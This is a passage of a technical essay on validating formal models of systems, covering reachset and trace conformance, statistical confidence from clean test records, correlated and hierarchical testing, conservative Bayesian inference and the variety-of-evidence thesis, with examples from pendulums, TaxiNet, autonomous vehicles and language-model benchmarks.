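Conformance covers everything the system could do, which is more than anyone can measure. One accurate reading outside the model's set refutes reachset conformance, but even a thousand readings inside the set don't guarantee that the next one will be. (A model that allows every output would pass any number of such tests.) Lützow and Althoff therefore refer to checking conformance for the given samples, not proving it. Althoff (2023), in *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023*, presents a program for such checks and describes their benefit as carrying safety results over to "all previous observations". But a team already knows the outcomes of the runs it observed and usually cares more about future runs.

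Programs can rarely calculate the reachable set of a nonlinear model exactly, so they return a somewhat larger one. A reading can therefore pass the check even though it lies outside the true set. According to Lützow and Althoff, safety results still carry over if the later proof uses the same program or one that returns even larger sets.

Lützow and colleagues (2026) add a statistical guarantee about runs not yet measured. Their method starts from a given formula for the system, such as the textbook equation of a pendulum, and allows the real values to deviate from it. For the pendulum, five numbers set the largest permitted deviations in the starting angle, starting speed, torque, disturbance and sensor noise. They then use an optimisation program to look for the five numbers that keep the reachable sets as small as possible while the model still allows every measured run.

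The guarantee about new runs comes from the small number of adjustable values. Call this number d, and imagine fitting the model to n measured runs and one new run together, all drawn independently from the same distribution. At most d of these n + 1 runs hold the solution in place, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. The new run is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the chance that it is one of those d is at most d/(n + 1). If it is not, the model fitted to the n measured runs already allows it. On average over possible sets of measured runs, the probability that the model allows a new run is therefore at least

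$$1 - \frac{d}{n+1}.$$

With 500 runs and five adjustable values, the model allows at least 99% of future runs on average. An unrepresentative set of measurements could give a lower share, but a second bound limits the chance of this. With these 500 runs, the chance that the model allows less than 95% of future runs is below one in a million. Raising the 95% to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs.

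Lützow and colleagues tested these bounds on a simulated pendulum that was 5% longer than the formula assumed. They fitted 2,400 models and checked each on 1,000 new runs. Five models fell short of the second bound, fewer than the 24 allowed at a confidence level of 99%.

The guarantee still allows some future runs to fall outside the model, and the proof does not apply to those runs. It also concerns measured values, which may differ from the true ones because of sensor noise. Its most restrictive condition is that the measured runs come from the same distribution as the runs in use. If engineers design the test runs to disturb the machine as much as possible, the guarantee holds for runs designed that way. Lützow and colleagues state that it does not hold under changed operating conditions. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical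 Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) is less careful and promises coverage "even for untested conditions", which can be true only if those conditions belong to the distribution that the tests sampled.

Reachset conformance provably still holds when engineers connect parts in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. A car maker can therefore validate the parts of a brake system separately and combine the models. If the system has five parts that each come in four versions, this takes 20 analyses instead of the 1,024 needed to cover every combination.

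The pendulum experiments also measured how often a model built for one relation satisfied the others. The table gives the share of new runs for which each relation held after the model was fitted to 200 runs.

| Model built for | Reachset | Trace | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Trace conformance | 99% | 98% | 5% |
| Simulation conformance | 100% | 100% | 99% |

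The top row contains zeros because a reachset fit allows a different disturbance for each reading. It can match the first reading with a start too far to the left and the second with a start too far to the right, although the pendulum started only once. A trace fit has to match the whole run with one start and one sequence of disturbances.

For a simulated drone, the models' reachable sets were only 1% larger under trace conformance than under reachset conformance, but 67% larger under simulation conformance. Trace conformance is not always easy to obtain, however. In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff (2024) used the weaker reachset conformance for robots that strike a surface, because they considered the stricter relations harder to achieve with arbitrary disturbances and sensor noise.

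### Frequencies, averages and calibrated forecasts

Containment leaves out how often things happen. A model agrees with a system in distribution if it gives every outcome the same probability as the system does. (An interval model needs only to contain the system's probabilities in its ranges.) Statisticians often measure the remaining disagreement by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two probabilities of any event A:

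$$\delta = \max_A\, |P_{\text{system}}(A) - P_{\text{model}}(A)|.$$

Suppose this distance is 0.01 for complete runs. If the model's probability of failure is 20%, the system's is between 19% and 21%, which is accurate enough for most decisions. But if the model's probability of failure is one in a million, the system's could be as high as about 1%. This level of agreement is therefore good evidence about how often common events occur, but is of little use for rare ones.

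The model may also match the system's distribution of single outputs but be wrong about sequences. Suppose a network misreads 10% of camera frames, and the model treats these errors as independent. The model then gives a 0.1% probability that three given frames in a row are all misread. If the network's errors actually come in unbroken runs of ten, with one run in every 100 frames, the model still has the right error rate for single frames. But the network misreads all three frames in 8% of groups of three successive frames, which is 80 times the model's figure. If a vehicle can survive two misread frames in a row but not three, the model can't be used to judge its safety.

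Average predictive accuracy is weaker again, because it reduces all the disagreements to one number. A model might predict the lane network's estimates to within 1 centimetre in 999 frames out of 1,000 but be off by 3 metres in the remaining one. Its mean error would be at most about 1.3 centimetres, but that one estimate could cause the vehicle to cross the line. Conventional engineering models can have this problem because engineers usually fit them to typical behaviour. As Lützow, Urbano and colleagues describe, engineers may then discover the mismatch only in late testing, when redesign costs most.

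Calibration applies to models that forecast probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply, so that it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. In symbols,

$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{forecast} = p) = p.$$

A calibrated forecast can still be badly wrong for a group of cases that someone cares about. TaxiNet's heading estimates were correct for 70% of Boeing's images overall, but for only 54% of the dark ones. A model that gave every image a 70% chance of a correct estimate would still be perfectly calibrated on the full set. Checking calibration separately in bright and dark images would expose the problem, because someone has already thought to divide the images by lighting.

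### Agreement when someone changes the network

The relations so far concern what a system does when it runs undisturbed. Researchers who study the inside of a neural network also want to know whether a formal model describes how the network produces its outputs. They test this by changing part of the network while it runs and comparing the result with the model's prediction. Causal abstraction is agreement of this kind. Each variable in the model corresponds to a part of the network, and changing that part has the effect the model predicts for changing the variable.

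Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a formal model represents it as first adding a and b to get a partial sum S, then adding c. A researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 7 and records the activity of the neurons that hold S according to the model. She then runs it on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the activity of those neurons with the recording. If the model is right, S is now 9 and the network will output 12. If the neurons instead hold the sum of b and c, they now hold 12 and the network will output 13. Both ways of adding give the same total on every ordinary input, so tests that leave the network's activity unchanged can't distinguish them. Atticus Geiger and colleagues, who developed this test for neural networks, call the replacement an interchange intervention.

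A model can pass every such test and still mislead someone who wants to switch an ability off. Suppose the network contains a second group of neurons that computes S only when the first group is silent. Interchange interventions give the first group activity from another ordinary input but never silence it, so all the results agree with the model. If a developer relies on the model and disables the first group to stop the network from adding, the network keeps adding by using the second.

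### World models written by language models

A formal model can be free of internal errors without agreeing with the system it is meant to describe. This matters for proposals such as Guaranteed Safe AI, which need a world model for each situation. Writing them all by hand is impractical, so Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, tested whether language models can write them. They gave five language models written descriptions of situations and asked for stochastic games, which resemble Markov decision processes with several players, each of whom may see only part of the situation.

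The team had written reference models for nine simple games. Each language model translated each game three times, giving 135 translations. A mechanical audit checked, among other things, that each translation ran, that its probabilities were consistent and that its states and actions fitted together. Of the 135 translations, 134 passed the audit, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly.

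The comparison ignored differences in names and order. It measured coverage, the share of the reference that a result reproduced, and precision, the share of the result that the reference justified. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, runs from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.366, with a median of 0.178. All 27 of Claude Opus 5's results passed the audit, but it had the lowest average score of the five, at 0.171, mostly because it added things the reference did not justify. For one game with two possible bids, it produced a version with four bids and 101 states, although the task prohibited inventing bids.

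The effect on safety depends on what a language model adds. An extra possible outcome of an action makes a worst-case analysis more cautious, much as a larger set did in the lane-keeping proof. An extra action is more dangerous, because a planner may choose a bid that does not exist. Leaving out a real outcome is also dangerous, because any analysis of the model will miss it. In another part of the study, which used open-ended situations, omissions were the main problem for four of the five language models. Their coverage was between 0.21 and 0.38, although Djaffal and colleagues measured it against a list of expected features because no complete reference existed.

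An automated check of the content also missed differences in structure. It passed all 135 game results. In cases about cultural norms, naming the country changed the average scores on this check by at most 0.019, even where it changed the models considerably. In a case about workplace power, Llama 3.3 wrote a model with 8 states when the description named India and a chain of 16 states when it named Native Americans in the United States.

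The figure of 28 exact matches probably understates the quality of the generated models, because the comparison penalises legitimate choices, such as splitting one state into two, and a situation may have several reasonable models. But the comparison stops after three moves, so an exact match could still diverge later. Djaffal and colleagues did not measure whether the differences led to worse plans, so some of the 106 valid but inexact models may have been good enough for planning.

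### Adequacy for a purpose

The philosopher of science Wendy Parker defends standards like "good enough for planning". She argues that people should evaluate a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than by how faithfully it represents its target overall. Adequacy in her sense also depends on who uses the model, how, and in what circumstances. The first pendulum model, in which friction holds the pendulum in place, is adequate for deciding how close to hang a shelf but not for predicting how often the pendulum crosses the middle. A model that takes two hours to analyse is inadequate for an operator who must decide within a minute, however accurate it is.

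This view fits the relations above well, because each carries over some properties and not others. It also makes testing more manageable, because a team can list the properties its decision depends on and test the agreement those properties require, instead of trying to show that the model is right in every respect, which nobody can do.

A model approved for one purpose may later be used for another that its conformance does not support. Suppose engineers approve a reachset-conformant model of a robot arm to show that the arm never reaches where a worker stands. A year later, another team uses the same model to show that the arm always releases a part before it turns. Reachset conformance does not support this second claim, because the claim is about the order of events. Neither the arm nor the model has changed, and the files still describe the model as validated.

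A defender of Parker's view can reply that the engineers approved the model for one purpose, so the second team has no approval to rely on. Judging models by their overall quality would not help, because even an excellent model is inadequate for some uses, and a high overall rating makes those uses harder to notice. This is a good answer about what an approval means, but in practice it helps the second team only if the team realises that its purpose is new, and a file marked "validated" gives it no reason to check whether the approval covers that purpose.

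The first team can make this easier by recording which relation it tested, with what tolerances and under what conditions. It could also aim for a stricter relation than it currently needs, which is sensible when the penalty is as small as the 1% in the drone experiment. Routine updates do not make the relation stricter. When a supplier replaces a component, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues recommend enlarging the model's uncertainty sets at once and then refitting them to new measurements. This restores reachset conformance for the altered machine but does not establish trace conformance. If the first team kept its complete recordings, however, the second can use them to test for trace conformance without running the arm again.

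## Counting tests and counting conditions

Once a team has chosen a relation, it tests whether the system satisfies it and may find no disagreements. For the lane-keeping vehicle, a disagreement is a frame in which the network's estimate falls outside the model's set. The value of finding none depends on the number of tests, but usually more on how many different conditions they came from.

### What a clean record shows

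Suppose each test has the same probability p of a disagreement and the tests are independent. The chance that n tests all agree is then (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation holds for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were above this limit, fewer than one in twenty such records would be clean, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher. This is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit for a count of zero. Fifty-nine clean tests give a limit of 5%, 299 give 1% and 1,000 give 0.3%.

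Passing every test may not distinguish a good system from a worse one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts meant to draw harmful answers from language models. A clean run, with no harmful answers, puts an upper bound of about 0.6% on the rate of harmful answers. But a model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of a clean run, and one with half that rate has a 77% chance, so a clean run is only weak evidence for the better model. A test on which the two models differ more can distinguish them in fewer trials. If an attack would succeed nine times in ten against the worse model and once in ten against the better one, a single failed attack favours the better model by nine to one. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 clean results on ordinary prompts to provide equally strong evidence.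 The attack's success rates are hypothetical, and a real team would have to measure them first.

The same formula applies to conditions. Suppose a team draws K conditions at random from all the conditions in which an airline will use TaxiNet, where each condition is, for example, one combination of airport, weather and hour. Now p is the share of conditions in which the model and the system disagree. A single photograph can't contradict a probability, so if the model is probabilistic, the two disagree in a condition when the error rate measured there is incompatible with the model's interval.

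If the team tests 59 conditions and finds no disagreement, it can say with 95% confidence that the model and the system agree in at least 95% of all the conditions. At the same confidence, they could still disagree in up to 26% of conditions if the team tests only ten, and in up to 63% if it tests only three. Testing a million photographs in each of those three conditions would make the team much surer about those three, but it would not lower the 63%.

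### Tests that share a condition

Often the team wants to know the overall disagreement rate, not the share of conditions that disagree. Both the number of tests and the number of conditions then matter. Let r be the correlation between the results of two tests from the same condition. It is zero if the condition makes no difference, and one if all the tests in a condition give the same result. With m tests in each condition, correlation makes the variance of their total 1 + (m − 1)r times as large as it would be for independent tests. An average over n tests is therefore only as precise as an average over

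$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. This number is the effective sample size. With ten conditions, 1,000 tests in each and r = 0.1, the 10,000 tests count as 10,000/100.9, or about 99. The limit on the disagreement rate rises from 0.03% to about 3%.

The same 10,000 tests are worth far more if the team spreads them over more conditions:

| Conditions | Tests in each | Effective sample size |
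|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 99 |
| 100 | 100 | 917 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5,263 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

With ten conditions the effective sample size can never exceed 10/0.1 = 100, even with a million tests in each.

The formula concerns the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide when the record is clean, but a hypothetical case suggests that it is a sensible one. Suppose that 26% of conditions are faulty, that 13% of tests in a faulty condition disagree, and that no other tests do. Then r = 0.1 and the overall disagreement rate is 3.4%. A thousand tests in a faulty condition would almost certainly expose it, but the team may not have drawn one. The chance that all ten conditions are sound is 0.74^10, or about 5%, so a clean record of 10,000 tests is just compatible with a disagreement rate of 3.4%.

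This effect can be large in language-model tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several questions about it wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for this tripled the standard error for Anthropic models on DROP, so the 9,622 questions gave about as precise an estimate as 1,000 independent ones would.

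Repeating the same test adds even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item ten times. The correlation between ratings of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93, so by the paper's calculation the ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

A team cannot estimate r from a record with no disagreements, because the results do not differ between conditions. It has to use results from an earlier version that had disagreements, or record something finer than pass or fail, such as how close each estimate came to the edge of the model's set.

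### Estimating how much conditions differ

A hierarchical model treats each condition as having its own disagreement rate and treats these rates as draws from a common distribution. The data then serve to estimate both the separate rates and the distribution. If the rates vary between conditions with variance τ², and single results vary within a condition with average variance σ², the average over K conditions with m tests each has variance

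$$\frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Km}.$$

More tests per condition reduce only the second term. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) illustrates this with 20 tasks, each run 20 times. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.025, but the hierarchical calculation gives 0.073 because there are only 20 tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies the same reasoning to several kinds of variation at once, using nine benchmarks for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with the help of surrounding software called a scaffold. Testing more tasks averages out the differences between tasks, but if a model does unusually well with one scaffold, only testing it with other scaffolds will average that out.

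Hierarchical models also improve the estimates for conditions with few tests. Suppose the rates follow a beta distribution with mean 2% that carries as much weight as 100 earlier tests with two disagreements. A new condition has two disagreements in 20 tests, a raw rate of 10%. The pooled estimate is (2 + 2)/(100 + 20), or 3.3%. With 200 disagreements in 2,000 tests, the raw rate would still be 10%, but the pooled estimate would be 9.6%, because the condition's own data would outweigh the beta distribution. Survey statisticians use similar methods for districts with few respondents, and *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) applies them to AI tests that report results by category.

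Pooling can mislead a team about the condition that matters most. If the 20 tests took place in fog and fog causes a 10% disagreement rate, the 3.3% figure is much too low. The calculation assumes that nothing known in advance sets fog apart from the other conditions, but an engineer who knows how cameras work may dispute that.

The fitted distribution also gives a forecast for an untested condition. In the example, a new condition has a 95% chance of a disagreement rate below 4.7%. This forecast depends on the shape of the distribution, which cannot be determined from a handful of conditions. MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, presents the same problem because its subjects fall into only four broad domains. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) therefore treats the four domains as fixed rather than estimating a population of domains from them.

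Leave-one-condition-out testing checks such forecasts directly. The team builds the formal model from all the conditions but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until each condition has been left out once. A random split of the data is a much less demanding test. If someone divides Boeing's TaxiNet photographs at random, both halves contain the same mixture of bright and dark images, so a table built from one half will do well on the other, even though a table built only from bright images would do badly on dark ones.

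Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, took a step in this direction with another taxiing network, in a flight simulator. They built a statistical model that predicts the network's error on each image, with a margin of uncertainty. They fitted it to 600 images from clear and overcast noons, then tested it on other images from the same two conditions. About 91% of the errors fell within two standard deviations of the prediction, rather than the expected 95%. They also tested it on a foggy noon and a clear evening, which they had not used in the fitting. The margins were noticeably wider, and the researchers concluded that neither the network nor the error model could be trusted in those conditions. Wider margins are a useful warning, but this comparison did not establish whether they were wide enough to contain the errors.

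Leaving out each of ten conditions in turn gives ten results, but they are not fully independent because any two of the fitted models share most of their data. Even ten independent successes would not rule out that the method fails in up to 26% of conditions. The team will also probably use a final model fitted to all ten conditions, which has not itself been tested on a held-out condition.

### Why a test counts only once

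The limit of 3/n depends on how likely a clean record would be if the disagreement rate were high. For tests that helped to build the model, this reasoning collapses. A team that enlarges the model's sets until they contain all 300 recorded estimates will have a clean record on those 300, whatever the rate is elsewhere. (The guarantee by Lützow and colleagues does use the fitting runs, but it makes up for this by counting the adjustable values, which the modeller must fix in advance.)

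Repairs have the same effect. Suppose 300 held-out tests reveal three disagreements, and the team enlarges the sets just enough to include them. Running the same 300 tests again will produce no disagreements, but the team cannot claim a limit of 1%. It can keep the limit for three disagreements in 300 tests, about 2.6%, because enlarging a set cannot create new disagreements. A repair that moves the sets or retrains the network might create some, so the 2.6% limit no longer applies. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes a strict rule that nuclear engineers follow. A reactor protection system that fails a test goes offline for repair, and testing then resumes with a new sequence of demands.

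Choosing among results can be just as misleading as fitting to them. Suppose a team builds 20 candidate models, each with a true disagreement rate of 5%, and gives each its own 59 tests. Any one model has about a 5% chance of passing all its tests, but the chance that at least one does is 63%. If the team reports only that model, the claimed "95% confidence" means very little. The team can correct for the choice by dividing the permitted 5% chance of passing by luck by 20, which raises the number of clean tests required from 59 to 117. This works only if the team counts every candidate, including those it abandoned early.

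Dropping conditions because their results were unfavorable is harder to correct. If a foggy day produces disagreements and someone excludes it on the assumption that the camera was dirty, the remaining record includes only days with results that nobody wanted to discard. Stopping as soon as the record looks good causes a similar problem, which statisticians have developed sequential tests to address. A team can avoid most of these problems by writing down the conditions, the number of tests and the grounds for exclusion before it begins.

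A developer may reuse a public benchmark without knowing it, because the questions may have entered the training data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST, the US standards institute, announced a programme in July 2026 that tests AI models on data their developers cannot see. Hidden data stay useful as a test for longer, but a developer who submits many versions and keeps the one with the best score is still using the test results to choose the model.

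### Conservative Bayesian inference

The calculations so far have used only the test results. Teams usually know something before testing, perhaps because they have verified a simple emergency-stop system that takes over when the network fails. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with the tests, but it requires a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before testing. Few people can justify a complete prior, and the result depends heavily on it when failures are rare. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor commits to only one or two features of the prior, then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior with those features would give.

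Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply this to deaths caused by autonomous vehicles in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, but the event could also be a disagreement between a model and a system. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. The assessor wants 95% confidence that the vehicle's rate is no higher than this figure, p. Before any road test, the assessor is 90% confident that the rate is at most ε = p/100, and has no further view about how the probability is distributed.

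The least favourable prior places the whole 90% exactly at ε and the other 10% just above p. A vehicle only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to tell from a safe one. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the vehicle meets the target is at least

$$\frac{0.9\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{0.9\,(1-\varepsilon)^n + 0.1\,(1-p)^n}.$$

The second term in the denominator shrinks faster as the miles accumulate, and confidence reaches 95% after 69 million miles. The zero-disagreement formula, which uses no prior knowledge, requires 275 million miles. With only 10% initial confidence in the same goal, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 476 million.

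The saving therefore comes entirely from the assessor's initial confidence. Before road testing, the assessor is already 90% sure that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers, which is a strong belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest supporting it with simulations, verification and the record of similar systems. The assessor must not count this evidence again among the tests. The two percentages also mean different things. One is the probability of the claim given a prior, and the other describes how rarely an unsafe vehicle would pass.

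The method requires many more miles after a failure. To support a rate of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the assessor needs 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. The least favourable prior now puts the 90% at the lowest rate that the assessor considers possible, here 10^−15 per mile, because a death would be extremely unlikely in such a safe vehicle. The required mileage depends on this lowest rate, so the assessor has to justify it too. If it were zero, no number of miles would be enough.

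The method can also count tests in one condition as partial evidence about another. Suppose the vehicle has driven the 69 million miles in one city, and the company wants to use it in a second. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the vehicle needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles in the second city, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor's only belief about the second city is how it compares with the first, whereas the assessor had direct 90% confidence to support the first claim.

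Salako and Zhao find that doubt about whether tests are independent can make confidence rise and then fall as clean tests accumulate. They allow some prior probability that successive tests tend to succeed or fail together. In their example, the assessor is 75% confident that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. A system that fails exactly that often would be expected to fail about 100 times in ten million demands. The least favourable prior gives no probability to a lower failure rate, so if all ten million demands are clean, the remaining explanation is that the tests were all alike, perhaps because they were too easy or because the test equipment missed failures. Confidence does not fall in this way if the assessor is instead confident that the system has no faults. But if that confidence starts at 70% and the doubt about independence is 10%, clean tests alone can never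 raise it above about 87.5%. More varied tests could reduce the doubt.

The level of detail in test records also matters. A vehicle's monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, but some logs record only that it failed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) compares assessors who have the same prior beliefs but different logs. After a single failure, the assessor with the coarse log can regain 95% confidence through further clean tests. The assessor who knows that the failure was a false alarm may never regain it, because their prior beliefs allow for a good monitor that never raises false alarms, and the failure rules that monitor out. The coarse log makes the system look more reliable only because it omits the type of failure. Teams that test formal models should therefore record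 what kind of disagreement occurred and in which condition.

### Conditions that experts chose

All the calculations about a population of conditions assume a random sample, but in practice experts usually choose the conditions. They may pick those they consider important, or those they can arrange in the time available. If all 59 conditions tested are dry and half of the system's use will be in the rain, the team learns nothing about that half, even if every test passes.

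Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) raise this objection to image test sets in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*. Developers collect the images from search engines or other convenient sources, and collecting more in the same way will not correct for what the method leaves out. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a survey of 250,000 people that was no more accurate than a random sample of ten. They also calculate that even a slight tendency to select easy images, with a correlation of 0.1 between selection and accuracy, could mean a tester needs half of all possible images to get within five percentage points of the true accuracy.

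This last calculation is less general than it sounds. By their own formula, a billion images out of 10^20 cannot have a correlation close to 0.1, because almost all the images are left out however the tester chooses. But even a tiny correlation can produce a large error, and the tester cannot tell from the sample how large it is, so the main objection stands. Miller avoids it when computing error bars only by assuming that the questions were drawn at random from a larger, unseen population, and benchmark writers seldom choose questions that way.

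One reply is to have experts define the operating domain first and then choose tests from it at random. An airline could list last year's taxi runs by airport, hour and weather, and randomly draw 59 of them to recreate in a simulator. Goldman and Tsotsos accept something similar for hospital X-rays. If a tester takes every image from one hospital over a year, and X-rays change little from year to year, the collection can serve as a random sample for that hospital. Using it for another hospital requires a further assumption.

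The domain can be very narrow. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a monitor's decisions in daylight on dry city streets, at junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second and with one version of the software. Random sampling is much easier to defend in a domain like this, but the result covers only a small part of the vehicle's use. To cover more, a team must either widen the domain, which makes random sampling harder to defend, or repeat the work for many narrow domains.

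The other reply is to make a claim only about the listed conditions, not the population they came from. Suppose a team runs 1,000 tests in each of three conditions and finds no disagreements. A condition with a disagreement rate above 0.3% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.3% in the worst of the three conditions, and so in any mixture of them. It needs no correction for the number of conditions, because all of them had to pass. The correlation r no longer matters, because it measured differences between conditions and this claim covers each condition separately. The tests within a condition must still be independent draws from the situations it contains, and photographs taken seconds apart are not independent.

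The same 3,000 tests thus support a limit of 0.3% for the three listed conditions, but they don't rule out that 63% of all conditions disagree. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction for language models between benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

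The narrower claim may be enough if an operator can keep the system within the listed conditions. An airport can forbid the use of TaxiNet outside clear daylight and check the weather before each run. A car maker has much less control, because a driver who sets out in sunshine may run into fog.

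## Independent sources of evidence and shared errors

Suppose the airline recreates its 59 conditions in a simulator and finds that the formal model and TaxiNet agree in all of them. If the simulator renders fog too thin, every foggy test is too easy, and adding more foggy airports won't reveal the problem. The simulator is an instrument, meaning something the team uses to produce the conditions or score the results. Labelled datasets and language models that grade answers are also instruments. Varying the conditions can't expose an error that an instrument makes in all of them, so the team also needs a second instrument that doesn't share the error.

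According to the variety-of-evidence thesis in the philosophy of science, diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more than uniform evidence does, provided that each piece of evidence would be equally strong on its own. Earlier proofs of the thesis assumed that the evidence is certain if the hypothesis is true. Without that assumption, Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found cases in which the thesis is false.

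### Two reports from one source

A simplified version of their model shows this. A team wants to know whether a formal model agrees with a network in fog, and a source reports either agreement or disagreement. With probability r, the source is reliable and always right. (This r is not the correlation from the previous section.) Otherwise, each of its reports is "agreement" with probability a, independent of the truth and of its other reports.

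If the formal model and the network really agree, two reports of agreement can come from a reliable source or from two lucky tosses. If they don't agree, only the tosses can produce them. Two such reports from one source therefore favour the hypothesis by a ratio of

$$\frac{r + (1-r)a^2}{(1-r)a^2},$$

while one report from each of two independent sources gives

$$\left(\frac{r + (1-r)a}{(1-r)a}\right)^2.$$

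With r = 0.1 and a = 0.2, two reports from a single source favour the hypothesis by 3.8 to 1, while one report from each of two sources favours it by only 2.4 to 1. A team that began at even odds would be 79% confident in the first case and 71% confident in the second.

The single source does better because repeated agreement also raises confidence in the source. An unreliable source would report agreement twice only 4% of the time, so two such reports raise the probability that the source is reliable from 10% to 58%. When two sources report agreement once each, the probability that each one is reliable rises only to 25%.

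Bovens and Hartmann prove that two agreeing reports from one source support a hypothesis more than one from each of two independent sources exactly when (1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than one half, where r is the probability that a source is reliable and a is the probability that an unreliable source reports agreement. This can't happen if either probability is at least one half. Few teams would knowingly use an instrument they thought 90% likely to be unreliable. Test instruments also often fail by being too easy to satisfy, so a is often high. The result therefore gives a team little reason to keep using a single simulator.

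### Sources with a fixed bias

The coin is also a strange model of a bad simulator, because a simulator that draws fog too thinly will do so every time. *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (Claveau, 2013) therefore gives an unreliable source a fixed bias. With probability a, the source always reports agreement, and otherwise it always reports disagreement.

A second report from the same source now adds nothing, because a reliable source would repeat itself and so would a biased one. The ratio stays where the first report left it, at (r + (1 − r)a)/((1 − r)a). The same numbers now favour two sources:

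| How an unreliable source behaves | Two reports from one source | One report from each of two sources |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin each time | 3.8 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| Has one fixed bias | 1.6 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |

Wrong labels and faulty simulators usually resemble the bottom row. A language model that grades the same answer differently on different days has both kinds of error. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* allows for both kinds and finds that the thesis still fails, but in considerably fewer cases than in either earlier model.

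Real sources are seldom completely independent. For instance, two simulators may use the same physics library. Claveau found that when sources are partly independent, slightly more independence can weaken the confirmation. His scale runs from 0, where two sources share all their faults, to 1, where they are fully independent. With the numbers above, two sources at 0.85 favour the hypothesis by 2.50 to 1, slightly more than the 2.42 to 1 at full independence. Such reversals occur in his model only if each source has at least an 82% chance of being unreliable.

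Landes (2020) objects in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* that Claveau's scale is inconsistent, and reports that the counterexamples disappear on a more natural one. Results from Claveau's formula support this objection. At 0.85 on his scale, the formula gives a 4.9% chance that one source is reliable and the other is biased towards agreement, compared with 3.6% at full independence, and it's hard to see why sharing some faults should make such mismatched pairs more common. If we instead suppose a 15% chance that the sources share everything and an 85% chance that they are independent, the ratio is 2.0 to 1, between the values for one source and for two.

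In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier extended the fixed-bias model to sources that test different consequences of a hypothesis. They found that fully independent instruments always supported the hypothesis more strongly than a fully shared one, but that small increases in independence sometimes weakened the support, even when the sources were probably reliable. They used Claveau's scale to get this second result, so Landes's objection applies to it too.

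Another of their results, which doesn't depend on the scale, concerns one instrument that tests two different things. Their numbers would fit a medical diagnosis. Suppose a third of patients with a disease have one symptom, compared with 1% of other people, and the same rates hold for a second symptom. One laboratory tests for both. It has a 75% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable laboratory has a one-in-three chance of always reporting "present". If the initial probability of the disease is 50%, a positive result for one symptom raises it to 79%. A positive result for the other symptom then lowers it to 67%. Only one in nine patients with the disease has both symptoms, whereas a laboratory biased towards "present" would always report both, so the second result is mostly evidence that the laboratory is unreliable.

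A simulator that keeps producing unlikely successes in new conditions deserves the same suspicion. The effect disappears if the hypothesis makes every success nearly certain, as the hypothesis of conformance often does. Claveau and Grenier seem right to conclude that the thesis is a rule of thumb with exceptions. Because of these exceptions, it makes sense to ask how an instrument might fail before deciding what a second one would add.

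### Different methods with a common weak point

Using different equipment does not guarantee independence. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with both electron and light microscopes, and after fixing the cells in several ways. Most biologists now think that preparing the samples created it. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, use this case to show how methods that look diverse can all depend on one faulty step.

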